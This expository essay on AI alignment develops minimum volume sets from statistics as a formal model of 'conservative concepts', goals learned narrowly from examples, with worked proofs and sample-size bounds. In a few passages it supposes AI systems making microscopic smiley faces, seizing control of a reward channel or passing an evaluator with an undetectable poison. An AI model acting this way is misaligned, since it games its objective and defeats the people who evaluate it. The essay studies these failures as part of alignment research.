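# Minimum volume sets as a formal model of narrow goal concepts

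## The problem of goals learned from examples

A minimum volume set is the smallest region of a space that holds a chosen share, say nine tenths, of what a random process produces. Statisticians use these sets to detect outliers and to show where data concentrate. They can also serve as a formal model of what AI safety researchers call a conservative concept, a category that fits the positive examples a person has given, is fairly simple, and includes as few other things as possible. The idea applies wherever people specify a machine's goal with examples instead of a definition. A finite list of examples fits many categories, and some of them contain things that nobody wanted.

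Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, explained the difficulty with seven numbers. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article he wrote for a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, a person with some category in mind answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. At least four readings fit all seven answers. They differ in how much else they let in, which is easy to count if one looks only at the whole numbers from 0 to 99:

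| Reading | Numbers it covers, 0 to 99 | New numbers it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 46 of them |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest candidate rule, so a learner that prefers simple rules will pick it. The three rejected numbers, 4, 14 and 28, give it no reason to do otherwise, since they all happen to be even. They carry no information about whether the category includes 9, −1, or 9 to the power 999, an odd number with 954 digits. This hardly matters in a guessing game, but it does when the learner has to produce the easiest instance of the category, or as many instances as it can.

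One very early proposal for aligning an AI with human values was to train it on smiling faces, as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. Yudkowsky worried that the simplest concept separating smiles from everything else in the training data would also cover microscopic smiley faces built out of molecules. An AI maximizing the number of smiles would then make the microscopic ones, because it could make far more of them from the same amount of matter. A conservative concept might cover only smiles on actual human heads whose owners are feeling pleasure. An AI with this narrower goal might still hand out heroin and breed more people, and Yudkowsky claimed only that its behavior would be closer to what its makers meant, not that the problem would be solved.

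Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the general mechanism in terms of variables. When an outcome has n features and the objective depends on only k of them, an optimiser will often push the remaining features to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score on the objective and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of those remaining features, the result can be very bad.

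### Burritos and screwdrivers

Yudkowsky's standard example of a neglected feature is poison. The task is to have an AI make a real burrito that a person can safely eat. The AI has seen five burritos and five other things. None of the ten contained botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule separating the two groups doesn't mention toxins. Someone could add a burrito laced with botulinum to the negative examples, but the AI might then learn to avoid botulinum and still allow ricin. Adding an example with ricin would still leave radioactive iodine-131. Each negative example rules out one way of going wrong, and somebody has to think of it first.

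A conservative concept relies on the positive examples to rule out bad outcomes. The five good burritos contain no botulinum, ricin, iodine-131, or any of the poisons that nobody thought to list, so a boundary drawn tightly around them excludes all of these. Because a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical to a camera, the concept has to apply to the AI's model of what caused its data, not to the images themselves. Yudkowsky paired conservative concepts with conservative planning, in which the AI also prefers familiar means. It buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building nanomachines to assemble the burrito, and it flags unusual steps for the user to check.

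A boundary can be too tight. The tightest one contains only the exact molecular arrangements of the five example burritos, so an AI with that concept could never make a sixth. Yudkowsky ruled this out by also requiring the concept to be simple, because a list of five molecular arrangements is a very long rule.

The same two pressures appear in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda that MIRI published in 2016. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a system that receives detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. They wanted a fairly average one. With the simplest concept, the system might make extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper and easier to produce. With a perfectly minimal concept, it might report that it cannot make any screwdriver, because only the 10,000 scanned ones qualify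 and it cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan. The concept therefore has to be narrow but still include screwdrivers that were not among the examples.

The agenda describes problems with each of the obvious ways to learn such a concept. One can train an ordinary classifier and have the system build whatever object the classifier accepts with most confidence. But this search leads to unusual cases that the training set hardly represents, and adding some of them to the training set leaves others behind. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, by default also learns a simple separation that is unreliable in such cases. A third method pairs a system that makes objects with a critic that tries to tell them from real examples. The critic may be too good at this. For example, if the system makes screwdrivers but lacks the exact shades of paint in the training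 set, the critic rejects every one.

Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, and even whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category with a real unity rather than a name for a handful of intuitions. The number example supports their doubt. Nothing in the seven answers favours the odd numbers from 3 to 19 over the primes from 3 to 19. The primes are the narrower set, but their rule needs the notion of a prime, and how much complexity that adds depends on which concepts the learner can already express.

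Before the agenda, its first author, Jessica Taylor, had already dropped negative examples altogether in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015). She imagined a system that studies the position of every atom in some real burritos, estimates how probable each possible arrangement is, and draws a new burrito from that estimate. She also proposed a measure of how unnatural the system's choices are compared with the originals. A commenter warned against reading "similar to the examples" too literally. Among all atomic arrangements closer to one training burrito than to any other, the commenter argued, the vast majority would be toxic, because acceptable burritos are a "narrow and twisty target" in the space of atoms. Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* (2016) considered a related case, in which a classifier should hand a question back to a human if the question is much more probable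 in use than it was in training.

### Whether caution needs a special design

Penalizing false positives more heavily than false negatives, a common adjustment for classifiers, does not solve this problem by itself. A reader of the Arbital article suggested a formula in which accepting a bad case counts a hundred times as much as rejecting a good one, plus a term for simplicity. Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of the suggestion by saying that the training data may be ambiguous in ways that nobody knows about. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven numbers, so its error penalty is zero however heavily errors are weighted. The formula would need negative examples from the places where nobody has thought to look.

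Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a deeper objection in a comment on the burrito problem (Christiano 2016). He distinguished two situations. In the first, people simply hope that the AI will extend the word "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and he felt "hopeless" about this. In the second, people have an evaluator, a process they can actually run that would tell a burrito from anything else given enough time. The only remaining worry is then that the AI will make mistakes, and he thought a capable learner would deal with this unprompted. Training rewards the AI when the evaluator accepts its burrito, and a doubtful burrito puts that reward at risk. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI can therefore learn it and make only definite burritos, without anyone building a conservative concept into it.

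Yudkowsky replied that he did not understand the argument, and asked whether it assumed an inviolable machine that rates burritos. He objected that an AI might seize control of the reward channel, or use a poison that the machine's builders had never heard of. He also thought that generalising cautiously from sample burritos was a much simpler problem than defining an ideal test for burritos, which would have to cover every poison people could detect given enough computing power.

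Christiano answered that the difficulty depends on how strong the evaluator has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful evaluator looks hard to build. If it need only be somewhat stronger than the AI making the burritos, the prospects are better, because it does not have to check every burrito. An evaluator that checks 1% of burritos can spend fifty times as much computation on each check as the AI spent on the burrito, and checking will still use only half as much computation overall as production. He guessed that a somewhat stronger evaluator would be enough, though he was not certain, and called finding a strategy that lets the evaluator win the biggest open problem for his approach.

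Christiano's argument seems right as far as it goes, but its conclusion is only about passing the evaluator. If the evaluator cannot detect some slow poison, it could definitely accept a burrito that contains it, and a learner that avoids only doubtful cases would not avoid that burrito. A tight boundary around the examples protects people without requiring a judge who can recognise every danger, because the protection comes from how the examples arose. Ordinary cooks do not put ricin or other exotic toxins in burritos, so the example burritos are free of them whether or not anyone could have detected them.

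It can also fail for that reason. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagined that a distant gamma-ray burst raised the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain while people were collecting the example burritos. The AI takes the high level to be part of what a burrito is. By the time it has to cook, the excess has faded, and ordinary burritos no longer qualify. But a few of the examples had scraps of tin foil in them, so the concept allows some metal, and the AI could fill a burrito with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon until the proportion of carbon-14 is right again. Armstrong admitted that the story is contrived, but used it to show that examples can share an accidental feature that powerful engineering can reproduce and normal cooking cannot, so the narrow concept favours the engineering.

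### A price on volume

In his Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) said the burrito concept he wanted should cover "as little area as possible" while leaving enough space around the examples for a new burrito. Alex Turner later opened a blog post with that passage and turned the area into a quantity that training could reduce.

Turner started from classifiers that recognise, say, cats and dogs and should answer "unknown" to anything else. A reader of his first draft, *Ambiguity detection* (2018), asked why one should not simply train on many pictures labelled "none of the above". Turner replied that such pictures bound the dog category only in the directions they cover, and that in other directions dog, cat and unknown would all extend more or less indefinitely. The reader thought that a broad enough sample of pictures from around the dog category, each labelled by people,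 could support a statistical guarantee, but conceded that the guarantee would not cover pictures chosen by an adversary.

Turner (2018), in *Open-Category Classification*, proposed instead to make every accepted input cost something. He defined V as the number of inputs that the classifier does not call unknown, divided by the number of all possible inputs. For a picture with a single grey pixel, which can take 256 values, a rule that answers "dog" up to 127 and "unknown" above it has V = 128/256, or one half. Training then looks for the classifier with the lowest total loss:

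total loss = L(y, f_θ(x)) + λ₁ · R(θ) + λ₂ · V̂(f_θ)

Here x is an input, y is its true label, and f_θ is the classifier, with adjustable parameters θ. L measures the classifier's error on x, and R measures its complexity. V̂ is a rescaled version of V, the share of input space that the classifier accepts. Turner thought the rescaling necessary because the raw share would be negligible next to the other terms. The total is the error on the examples plus penalties for complexity and volume, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. A comment under the post explains that the volume penalty has to be added because, if V̂ multiplied the error, a classifier could reduce the product to zero by calling everything unknown.

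The four readings of Yudkowsky's numbers illustrate the formula. If the possible inputs are the numbers from 0 to 99, V is 0.50 for all odd numbers, 0.09 for the odd numbers from 3 to 19, 0.07 for the primes and 0.04 for the bare list. In this example, the readings have made-up complexity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, λ₁ is 1, and there is no rescaling. All four readings fit the seven answers, so the error term is zero and the totals are as follows.

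| Reading | λ₂ = 0 | λ₂ = 10 | λ₂ = 60 | λ₂ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 1 | 6 | 31 | 51 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 11 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 3 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 5 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 9 |

With no penalty for volume, the broadest reading has the lowest total. As λ₂ grows, the lowest total moves down the table one row at a time until it reaches the bare list, which leaves the learner unable to produce anything new. The choice of λ₂ therefore trades narrowness against room for new instances. The seven answers do not determine its value, so the formula does not resolve the doubt about natural kinds, but it does reduce it to the choice of a number.

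Turner reported no experiment. He suggested trying the penalty first on very small input spaces, where a computer can count V directly. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, one can calculate V from the questions without running any inputs. No computer can count V directly for colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, because each consists of 196,608 numbers with 256 possible values each, which gives too many combinations to go through.

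Turner also noticed that a classifier trained this way may exclude a few of its training examples if covering them would mean accepting too much else. This suggests specifying the share of good cases the region must contain, which is easier to interpret than a penalty on volume, and then making the region as small as that share allows.

### Outcomes, probability and volume

An outcome is one complete result that an AI might bring about, and outcome space is the set of all possible outcomes, each described by a list of numbers. For example, suppose two numbers describe a burrito: its weight and its salt content, both in grams. Every conceivable burrito is then a point on a two-dimensional graph, including burritos that weigh four kilograms or are mostly salt.

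A probability distribution P gives, for each region of the sheet, the chance that the next burrito a person approves will fall there. The chance that it falls somewhere on the sheet is 1. The approved burritos the AI has seen are a sample of separate draws from P. Nobody can observe P directly, so the AI learns about it only from the sample.

The volume of a region is its size. When each outcome is described by two numbers, volume is area, so the rectangle from 400 to 500 grams of weight and from 2 to 4 grams of salt has a volume of 200. With three numbers it is ordinary volume, and even with a thousand, the volume of a box is still the product of its side lengths. The reference measure, μ, is the rule that assigns sizes to regions. Turner's V is one such rule, and it counts every possible input equally.

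A region can have a large volume but contain little of the probability. Burritos that weigh more than four kilograms fill most of a large sheet, but almost no approved burritos weigh that much. Density is probability per unit of volume. If the rectangle above holds 0.6 of the probability, its average density is 0.6 divided by 200, or 0.003. As the rectangle shrinks around a single point, its average density approaches the density at that point, which is high where approved burritos are common and low where they are rare.

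These terms also show how one definition can keep a region small while leaving room for new examples. Five exact points on the sheet have no area, so no region could be smaller. But if P spreads its probability smoothly, they also have no probability, because the next approved burrito will practically never match an earlier one exactly. A region that must hold nine tenths of P therefore has to contain burritos that nobody has made yet. An AI that knows only the sample could still get around this by drawing a tiny speck around each of the five points. Simplicity is therefore needed again, as a limit on the shapes the AI may choose from, called the candidate class.

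In this model, the goal an AI should learn from approved examples is the smallest region of outcome space, with size measured by μ, whose probability under P is at least a chosen level α.

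## The smallest region that holds most approved examples

Written as a formula, the problem is to

minimise μ(G) subject to P(G) ≥ α,

where G can be any region of outcome space. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, call a region that solves this problem a minimum volume set with mass at least α.

Someone has to supply each part of the formula. P, the distribution the approved examples come from, depends both on which outcomes occur and on which ones people accept, so a kind of burrito can have a low density because people dislike it or because hardly anyone makes it. The reference measure μ determines what counts as narrow. The mass level α is the minimum share of approvals the region must contain, so with α = 0.9 it may leave out at most one in ten.

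G must belong to the candidate class, which determines what counts as simple. An AI that knew a smooth P exactly would not need this restriction, but an AI that has to estimate the region from examples needs it to rule out tiny specks around them. The formula does not include unacceptable outcomes.

### Why the solution is a density level set

Suppose a region includes some outcomes with density 0.001 and leaves out others with density 0.004. Removing an area of 4 from the sparse outcomes loses a probability of 0.004, and adding an area of 1 from the denser outcomes restores it. The region now holds the same probability but is smaller by 3, so the original region was not the smallest. Such exchanges remain possible until every outcome inside the region is at least as dense as every outcome outside it.

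To turn this into a proof, let f(x) be the density of P at outcome x. Let L be the set of outcomes with f(x) ≥ γ, for some threshold γ > 0, and suppose L has probability exactly α. Let G be any other region with probability at least α. L∖G is the part of L outside G, and G∖L is the part of G outside L.

1. Every outcome in L∖G has density at least γ, so P(L∖G) ≥ γ · μ(L∖G).
2. Every outcome in G∖L has density below γ, so P(G∖L) ≤ γ · μ(G∖L).
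3. L and G share everything else, and G holds at least as much probability as L, so P(G∖L) ≥ P(L∖G).

Together these give γ · μ(G∖L) ≥ P(G∖L) ≥ P(L∖G) ≥ γ · μ(L∖G). Dividing by γ and adding μ(G∩L) to both sides gives μ(G) ≥ μ(L), so no region that meets the quota is smaller than L.

This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes the best way to test one hypothesis against another. Scott and Nowak explain the connection when μ is itself a probability distribution. The minimum volume set is then the acceptance region of the most powerful test of whether an outcome came from P or from μ, among tests that wrongly reject a share 1 − α of outcomes from P. If μ is ordinary volume, the alternative hypothesis is that the outcome was drawn uniformly from the whole space.

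The proof assumed that some level set has probability exactly α. That can fail if the density is flat, meaning that it has the same value over a whole region. Scott and Nowak therefore state a more general lemma, which they take from *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, by Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues. If P has a density relative to μ, there is a threshold γ_α such that every minimum volume set G* satisfies

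{x : f(x) > γ_α} ⊂ G* ⊂ {x : f(x) ≥ γ_α}.

Apart from differences of zero volume, the set must contain every outcome with density above the threshold and none with density below it. If the outcomes exactly at the threshold have zero volume, all three sets coincide. Otherwise, the formula does not determine which of those outcomes belong. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, give a density that equals 1/2 between 0 and 1 and is lower elsewhere. At the threshold 1/2, the set on the left of the lemma is empty and the set on the right is the whole interval from 0 to 1. With α = 0.3, any part of that interval with a total length of 0.6 is a minimum volume set. It could be the stretch from 0 to 0.6, the stretch from 0.4 to 1, or a hundred scattered pieces, and an AI could end up with any of these as its goal.

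*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) explains that if the density is bounded and has no flat parts, there is only one minimum volume set for each α, apart from differences of zero volume, and its probability is exactly α.

### One peak and two peaks

Suppose we describe a burrito by how many standard deviations its weight is above or below the average. If approved burritos follow the normal distribution N(0,1), the density is highest at 0 and falls off equally on both sides, so every level set is an interval centred on 0.

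| α | Smallest region | Length | Density at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.67 to 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.318 |
| 0.90 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 3.29 | 0.103 |
| 0.95 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 3.92 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | −2.58 to 2.58 | 5.15 | 0.014 |

Raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.23 to the length. An interval of that length at the centre would hold 46% of all approvals. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (Ohn, 2026) shows that, in general, the smallest volume grows at a rate of 1/γ_α as α rises, so each further approval adds more volume than the one before. At α = 1 the region is the whole line and excludes nothing, which is the plainest reason for a quota below 1.

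Now suppose people approve two kinds of burrito equally often. Small ones weigh 200 grams on average and large ones 600 grams, and the weights of each kind follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 grams. For α = 0.9, the smallest region has two pieces, from 118 to 282 grams and from 518 to 682 grams, with a total length of 329 grams. It excludes a 400-gram burrito because the probability density at that weight is nearly 400 times lower than the threshold.

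If the candidate class contains only single intervals, the smallest region that qualifies runs from 136 to 664 grams. Almost half of those 528 grams are the gap between the two kinds, which holds only 5% of approvals. A restriction to simple shapes can therefore make the AI accept outcomes that people almost never approved. Allowing two intervals lets the region leave out the gap here, but someone has to decide how many intervals to allow. With one interval per example, the region shrinks to specks around the examples again.

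### A price in place of a quota

The same regions solve a problem with no quota in it, which is to

maximise P(G) − λ · μ(G).

Statisticians call this quantity the excess mass. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan et al., 2025) traces it to John Hartigan, who proposed it in 1987 to test whether a distribution has a single peak. The number λ is the amount of probability subtracted for each unit of volume. Turner similarly penalized volume, but counted classification errors instead of lost probability.

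We can derive this form by replacing the requirement that P(G) reach α with a penalty of 1/λ units of volume for each unit of missing probability. The task is then to minimise μ(G) + (α − P(G))/λ. Since α is fixed, multiplying by −λ and dropping the constant turns this into maximising P(G) − λμ(G).

The solution is easy to read off once both terms are integrals over G:

P(G) − λ · μ(G) = ∫_G (f(x) − λ) dμ(x).

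Each outcome in the region adds f(x) − λ to the total. Outcomes with density above λ raise the total, those below λ lower it, and those exactly at λ leave it unchanged. The level set at λ therefore maximizes the total, and setting λ = γ_α gives the minimum volume set for α.

The integral also shows where any wasted volume comes from. A region G can differ from the minimum volume set G* by including outcomes that are too sparse or by leaving out outcomes that are dense enough. Each such outcome lowers the excess mass by its distance from the threshold, |f(x) − γ_α|. When G* has probability exactly α, rearranging gives

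μ(G) − μ(G*) = (P(G) − α)/γ_α + (1/γ_α) ∫ |f(x) − γ_α| dμ(x),

where the integral covers the outcomes that belong to one region but not the other. Ohn uses this split for regions that predict a future observation. The first term is volume spent on holding more than the quota, and the second is volume wasted on the wrong outcomes. The single interval from 136 to 664 grams meets the quota exactly, so its first term is zero and all of its extra 199 grams come from the second.

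Gao and colleagues describe the price and the quota as equivalent even when G must come from a candidate class. That is too strong. Suppose the class has only three regions:

| Region | Probability | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.95 | 4.2 |

A quota of 0.9 selects B. But B has a lower excess mass than C whenever λ is below 0.25, and a lower excess mass than A whenever λ is above 0.133, so no value of λ selects B. Scott and Nowak found the same problem with regions built from decision trees, where varying λ reached many values of α but not all of them.

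### Why the quota is easier to choose

A person can say what α = 0.9 means without knowing anything about P. Choosing a sensible λ is much harder, because λ is a density, and densities depend on the units of volume. The rectangle of burritos in the previous section had an average density of 0.003 with salt measured in grams. In milligrams, every area is 1,000 times as large, so the average density is 0.000003, and a threshold of 0.001 that the rectangle passed before would now exclude it. Changing the units doesn't affect which region the quota selects, because multiplying μ by a constant multiplies the volume of every region by the same number, so the smallest region remains smallest.

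Scott and Nowak give a second version of the argument. Suppose μ measures a region as a share of some bounded space of possible outcomes, as Turner's V did. Someone then doubles the space by adding outcomes that never occur in practice. Every old region's share halves and every density doubles, so a fixed λ now lets in more outcomes, while a fixed α gives the same region as before. (Changes that stretch some parts of the space more than others, such as replacing weight by its logarithm, can alter the minimum volume set too.)

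A third formulation fixes the volume and selects the region of that size with the most probability. *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set* (2020) lists it beside these two. It might appeal to someone who wants to limit an AI's freedom directly. But a volume limit depends on the units, just as a penalty per unit of volume does, and people would still have to work out what share of their approved examples the region covers.

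### What the quota leaves out

With α = 0.9, a tenth of approvals fall outside the region. By the proof above, these are the approvals with the lowest density, whether or not they were correct. Gao and colleagues note that the left-out share of the data "could be outliers", and the statistician Peter Rousseeuw used the smallest ellipsoid around part of a data set to estimate its centre and spread without letting outliers distort them. However, a correct approval can also be an outlier if few other approved examples resemble it.

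Suppose that 95% of approvals follow N(0,1) and the other 5% are errors, in which an inspector mistakenly approves burritos that a faulty machine has overfilled by almost exactly the same amount each time. The errors are spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01 near 10, so their density is 0.05/0.01 = 5. The density of the good outcomes is at most 0.95 × 0.399, or about 0.38. The smallest region therefore includes the errors before any good outcomes, because the errors are denser.

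| α | Good outcomes inside the region | Share of good outcomes kept | Share of errors kept | Errors as a share of the region's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.94 to 1.94 | 94.7% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | −1.62 to 1.62 | 89.5% | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.63 | 47.4% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.07 | 5.3% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05 | none | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering α makes things worse, because the region loses good burritos from its edges but keeps every error. At α = 0.05, it contains only errors. Preferring small regions favours a mistake that people repeat exactly, because including it adds almost no volume.

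If the errors were spread evenly from 5 to 105 instead, their density would be 0.0005, and the smallest region for α = 0.9 would run from −1.94 to 1.94 and contain none of them. As long as the errors stay well away from the good outcomes, the region for α = 0.9 includes all the errors if they cover a width of less than about 0.49 and none if they cover more than about 0.86. Between those widths, the error density is exactly the threshold, so the region contains only part of the error interval, and the formula does not determine which part.

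The calculation would be the same if the scattered approvals were unusual burritos that people really wanted rather than errors. A quota of 0.9 would exclude them all. This is the safer way to fail, since an AI that never makes an unusual burrito does less harm than one that copies a mistake. But the people who wanted those burritos would still lose out, and most of the loss would fall on people with uncommon needs.

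Work on anomaly detection often relies on the assumption, described in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), that normal data are concentrated and anomalies are not. If so, a tighter boundary should generally exclude contamination, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) expects. But *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) distinguishes scattered outliers from anomalies that form their own clusters, often far from the rest of the data.

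Mistaken approvals can plausibly cluster, because people tend to overlook the same things. Factory inspectors may miss certain types of defect up to 25% of the time, according to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of systems that look for faults in photographs of products. The study replaced 4%, 8% and 16% of the good training images with defective ones. The score of the most accurate of six detectors fell modestly, from 89.2 with clean data to 84.7 at 16%, on a scale where 100 means that the detector rates every defective image as more suspicious than every good one. But the defective images came from the general test set and presumably showed a mixture of faults, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when inspectors repeatedly miss the same fault.

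Knowing how many approvals are wrong would not be enough either. Most robust detectors need the exact proportion of bad examples in advance, as *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out, but people rarely know it. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) reports that studies typically consider proportions from 0% to 20%. In the burrito case, someone who knew that exactly 5% of approvals were wrong might set α to 0.95, but the region would still contain every error, as the first row of the table shows.

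Another remedy assumes that contamination lies where good data are sparse. *Robust Kernel Density Estimation by Scaling and Projection in Hilbert Space* (2014) estimates the density of all the data together, then moves weight from low-density areas to high-density ones. The errors near 10 fit this assumption, since there are almost no good burritos there. But the combined density is highest there, so the adjustment would leave the cluster in place.

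Restricting the candidate class helps in this example. If the region must be a single interval, it cannot reach the errors without also covering the empty stretch between 2 and 10. For α = 0.9, the shortest interval runs from −1.94 to 1.94 and excludes the errors. For α = 0.96, however, the good outcomes alone fall short of the required share, so the shortest interval runs from −1.73 to just past 10 and includes both the empty stretch and the errors.

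The same restriction did harm in the example with two sizes of burrito, where it made the region include the sizes between the two that people wanted. In both cases P has two separate peaks, and its shape doesn't show whether the second comes from a popular product or a faulty machine. Someone would have to inspect those burritos again to find out.

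## Estimating the region from a finite sample

An AI can estimate P(G), the probability of a region G, as the share of its n examples that lie in G, written P̂(G). This works well if someone chose the region before collecting the examples, but the estimate can be far off if they chose it afterwards to fit the examples. For instance, the specks around the five burritos contain all of the examples but almost none of the probability.

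Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* that the error of this count is exactly a generalisation gap, the difference between how a learned rule does on its training data and on new data. They also construct a case in which no method can estimate the probability reliably. For example, suppose burritos have 33 yes-or-no features. One particular feature is present in every approved burrito, and each of the other 32 appears at random in half of them. After five examples, there is a 37% chance that exactly one of the 32 has appeared in all five. The region "burritos with this feature" then holds either all approved burritos or half of them, depending on which of the two features the AI picked, and the five examples give no way to tell which.

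Specks of a fixed size are easier to detect, because one can leave out each example in turn and check whether it falls inside a speck around one of the others. The fraction that do is an estimate of the probability that a new example would fall inside the specks. Feldman and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whatever P is. For the five burritos, no left-out example would fall inside another's speck, so the estimate would correctly be 0.

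### Counting with a tolerance

Scott and Nowak deal with the gap by limiting the candidate class and allowing a tolerance, φ. The tolerance has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, P̂(G) and P(G) differ by no more than φ for every candidate region at once. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. The number δ is the risk of an unlucky sample that one is willing to run, for example 0.05. The procedure has three steps:

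1. For each candidate region G, count the examples inside it and divide by n to get P̂(G).
2. Keep the regions with P̂(G) ≥ α − φ.
3. Choose the smallest of these, as measured by μ.

Scott and Nowak call this MV-ERM, by analogy with empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. If α is 0.9 and φ is 0.05, a region passes the second step when it contains at least 85% of the examples.

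Let G_α be the smallest candidate region whose true probability is at least α, and let Ĝ be the region that the procedure chooses. Scott and Nowak's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both

P(Ĝ) ≥ α − 2φ and μ(Ĝ) ≤ μ(G_α).

The missing mass is at most 2φ, and the region is no larger than the best one in the class. This holds for any sample in which every count is accurate to within φ.

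- G_α has a true probability of at least α, so its share of the examples is at least α − φ and it passes the second step. Since Ĝ is the smallest region that passes, it is no larger than G_α.
- Ĝ also passed, so its share of the examples is at least α − φ. Its true probability is at most φ lower than that, so it is at least α − 2φ.

Sampling error affects only the region's probability, so the region may leave out too many good outcomes but won't be larger than the best candidate. A conservative concept should err in this direction. The theorem does not help if the class of candidate regions is a poor fit, as single intervals were for the two sizes of burrito.

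Scott and Nowak let users choose how to divide the error between probability and volume by multiplying φ in the second step by a number ν between −1 and 1. With ν = −1, a region must contain a share α + φ of the points to pass, so its true probability is at least α with probability 1 − δ, but its volume is only guaranteed not to exceed that of the best candidate holding α + 2φ. Their example uses 10,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution on a square divided into a 15 by 15 grid, for which φ is about 0.09. With a quota of 0.8, a region therefore has to contain 71%, 80% or 89% of the points when ν is 1, 0 or −1. The smallest regions that hold those shares of the distribution cover about 18%, 23% and 31% of the square.

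In Scott and Nowak's repeated trials, ν = 0 gave a lower total error than ν = 1. But that total counts missing mass and excess volume equally, so someone who worries more about extra volume than about lost approvals has a reason to keep ν at 1.

### How large the tolerance has to be

The more varied the candidate regions are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the sample by luck, so φ has to be larger. One measure of variety is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number V for which some set of V points exists from which the class can pick out every possible subset. Intervals on a line have V = 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one, or neither, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Balls in d dimensions have V = d + 1. For a class with VC dimension V, the following tolerance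 is large enough:

φ = √(32 · (V ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n).

Suppose ten numbers describe each outcome and the candidates are balls, so V = 11. To keep the missing mass to 0.1, φ has to be 0.05. With δ = 0.05, the formula from Scott and Nowak then gives

n = 12,800 × (11 ln n + 5.08),

and the solution is about 2.1 million examples. With fewer than about 18,000, 2φ is greater than 0.9, so for a quota of 0.9 the theorem does not promise that the region holds any probability at all.

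A second formula applies when every candidate region has a description in bits. The descriptions must form a prefix code, in which no description is the beginning of another. This limits how many regions can have short ones, because the sum of 2^(−L) over all regions, where L is the length of each description, cannot exceed 1. The tolerance for a region with an L-bit description is

φ(G) = √((L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

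For any single region, the chance that the fraction of sample points in it differs from its true probability by more than φ is at most 2e^(−2nφ²). The formula comes from setting this bound equal to δ · 2^(−L), which gives regions with longer descriptions a smaller share of the total risk. The bounds for all regions add up to at most δ. The following numbers use δ = 0.05.

| Length of description | φ with 100 examples | φ with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a missing mass of 0.1 |
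|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.23 | 0.02 | 2,100 |
| 100 bits | 0.60 | 0.06 | 14,600 |
| 1,000 bits | 1.87 | 0.19 | 139,000 |

For a 100-bit region and 10,000 examples, the missing mass is at most 0.12, which is tolerable. With 100 examples, the bound is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the missing mass is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The two formulas can give very different answers for nearly the same shapes. A ball in ten dimensions takes eleven numbers, ten for its centre and one for its radius. If we round each number to one of 1,024 values, the ball has a 110-bit description, and the second formula gives a sample size of about 16,000 instead of 2.1 million. Rounding adds some volume, since a ball whose radius is 1% larger than necessary has about 10% more volume in ten dimensions. But the VC figure seems to be large mostly because the formula has to cover every class with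 V = 11, not because balls are especially hard to learn. Both formulas also cover the worst possible P, so their sample sizes are sufficient, but an easier distribution may need far fewer examples.

### Five burritos

Yudkowsky's AI had seen five good burritos. Suppose someone chooses a single region before looking at them, and all five fall inside it. A region that holds only 55% of good burritos will contain all five about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. So even in this easiest case, five examples cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that 45% of good burritos lie outside the region.

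The problem is worse if the AI chooses the region after seeing the burritos. For a 100-bit region and five examples, φ is 2.7, so α − φ is negative and every 100-bit region passes the second step. The procedure then picks the smallest region in the class, which may well contain no outcomes, and an AI with that goal would do no harm but would not make a burrito.

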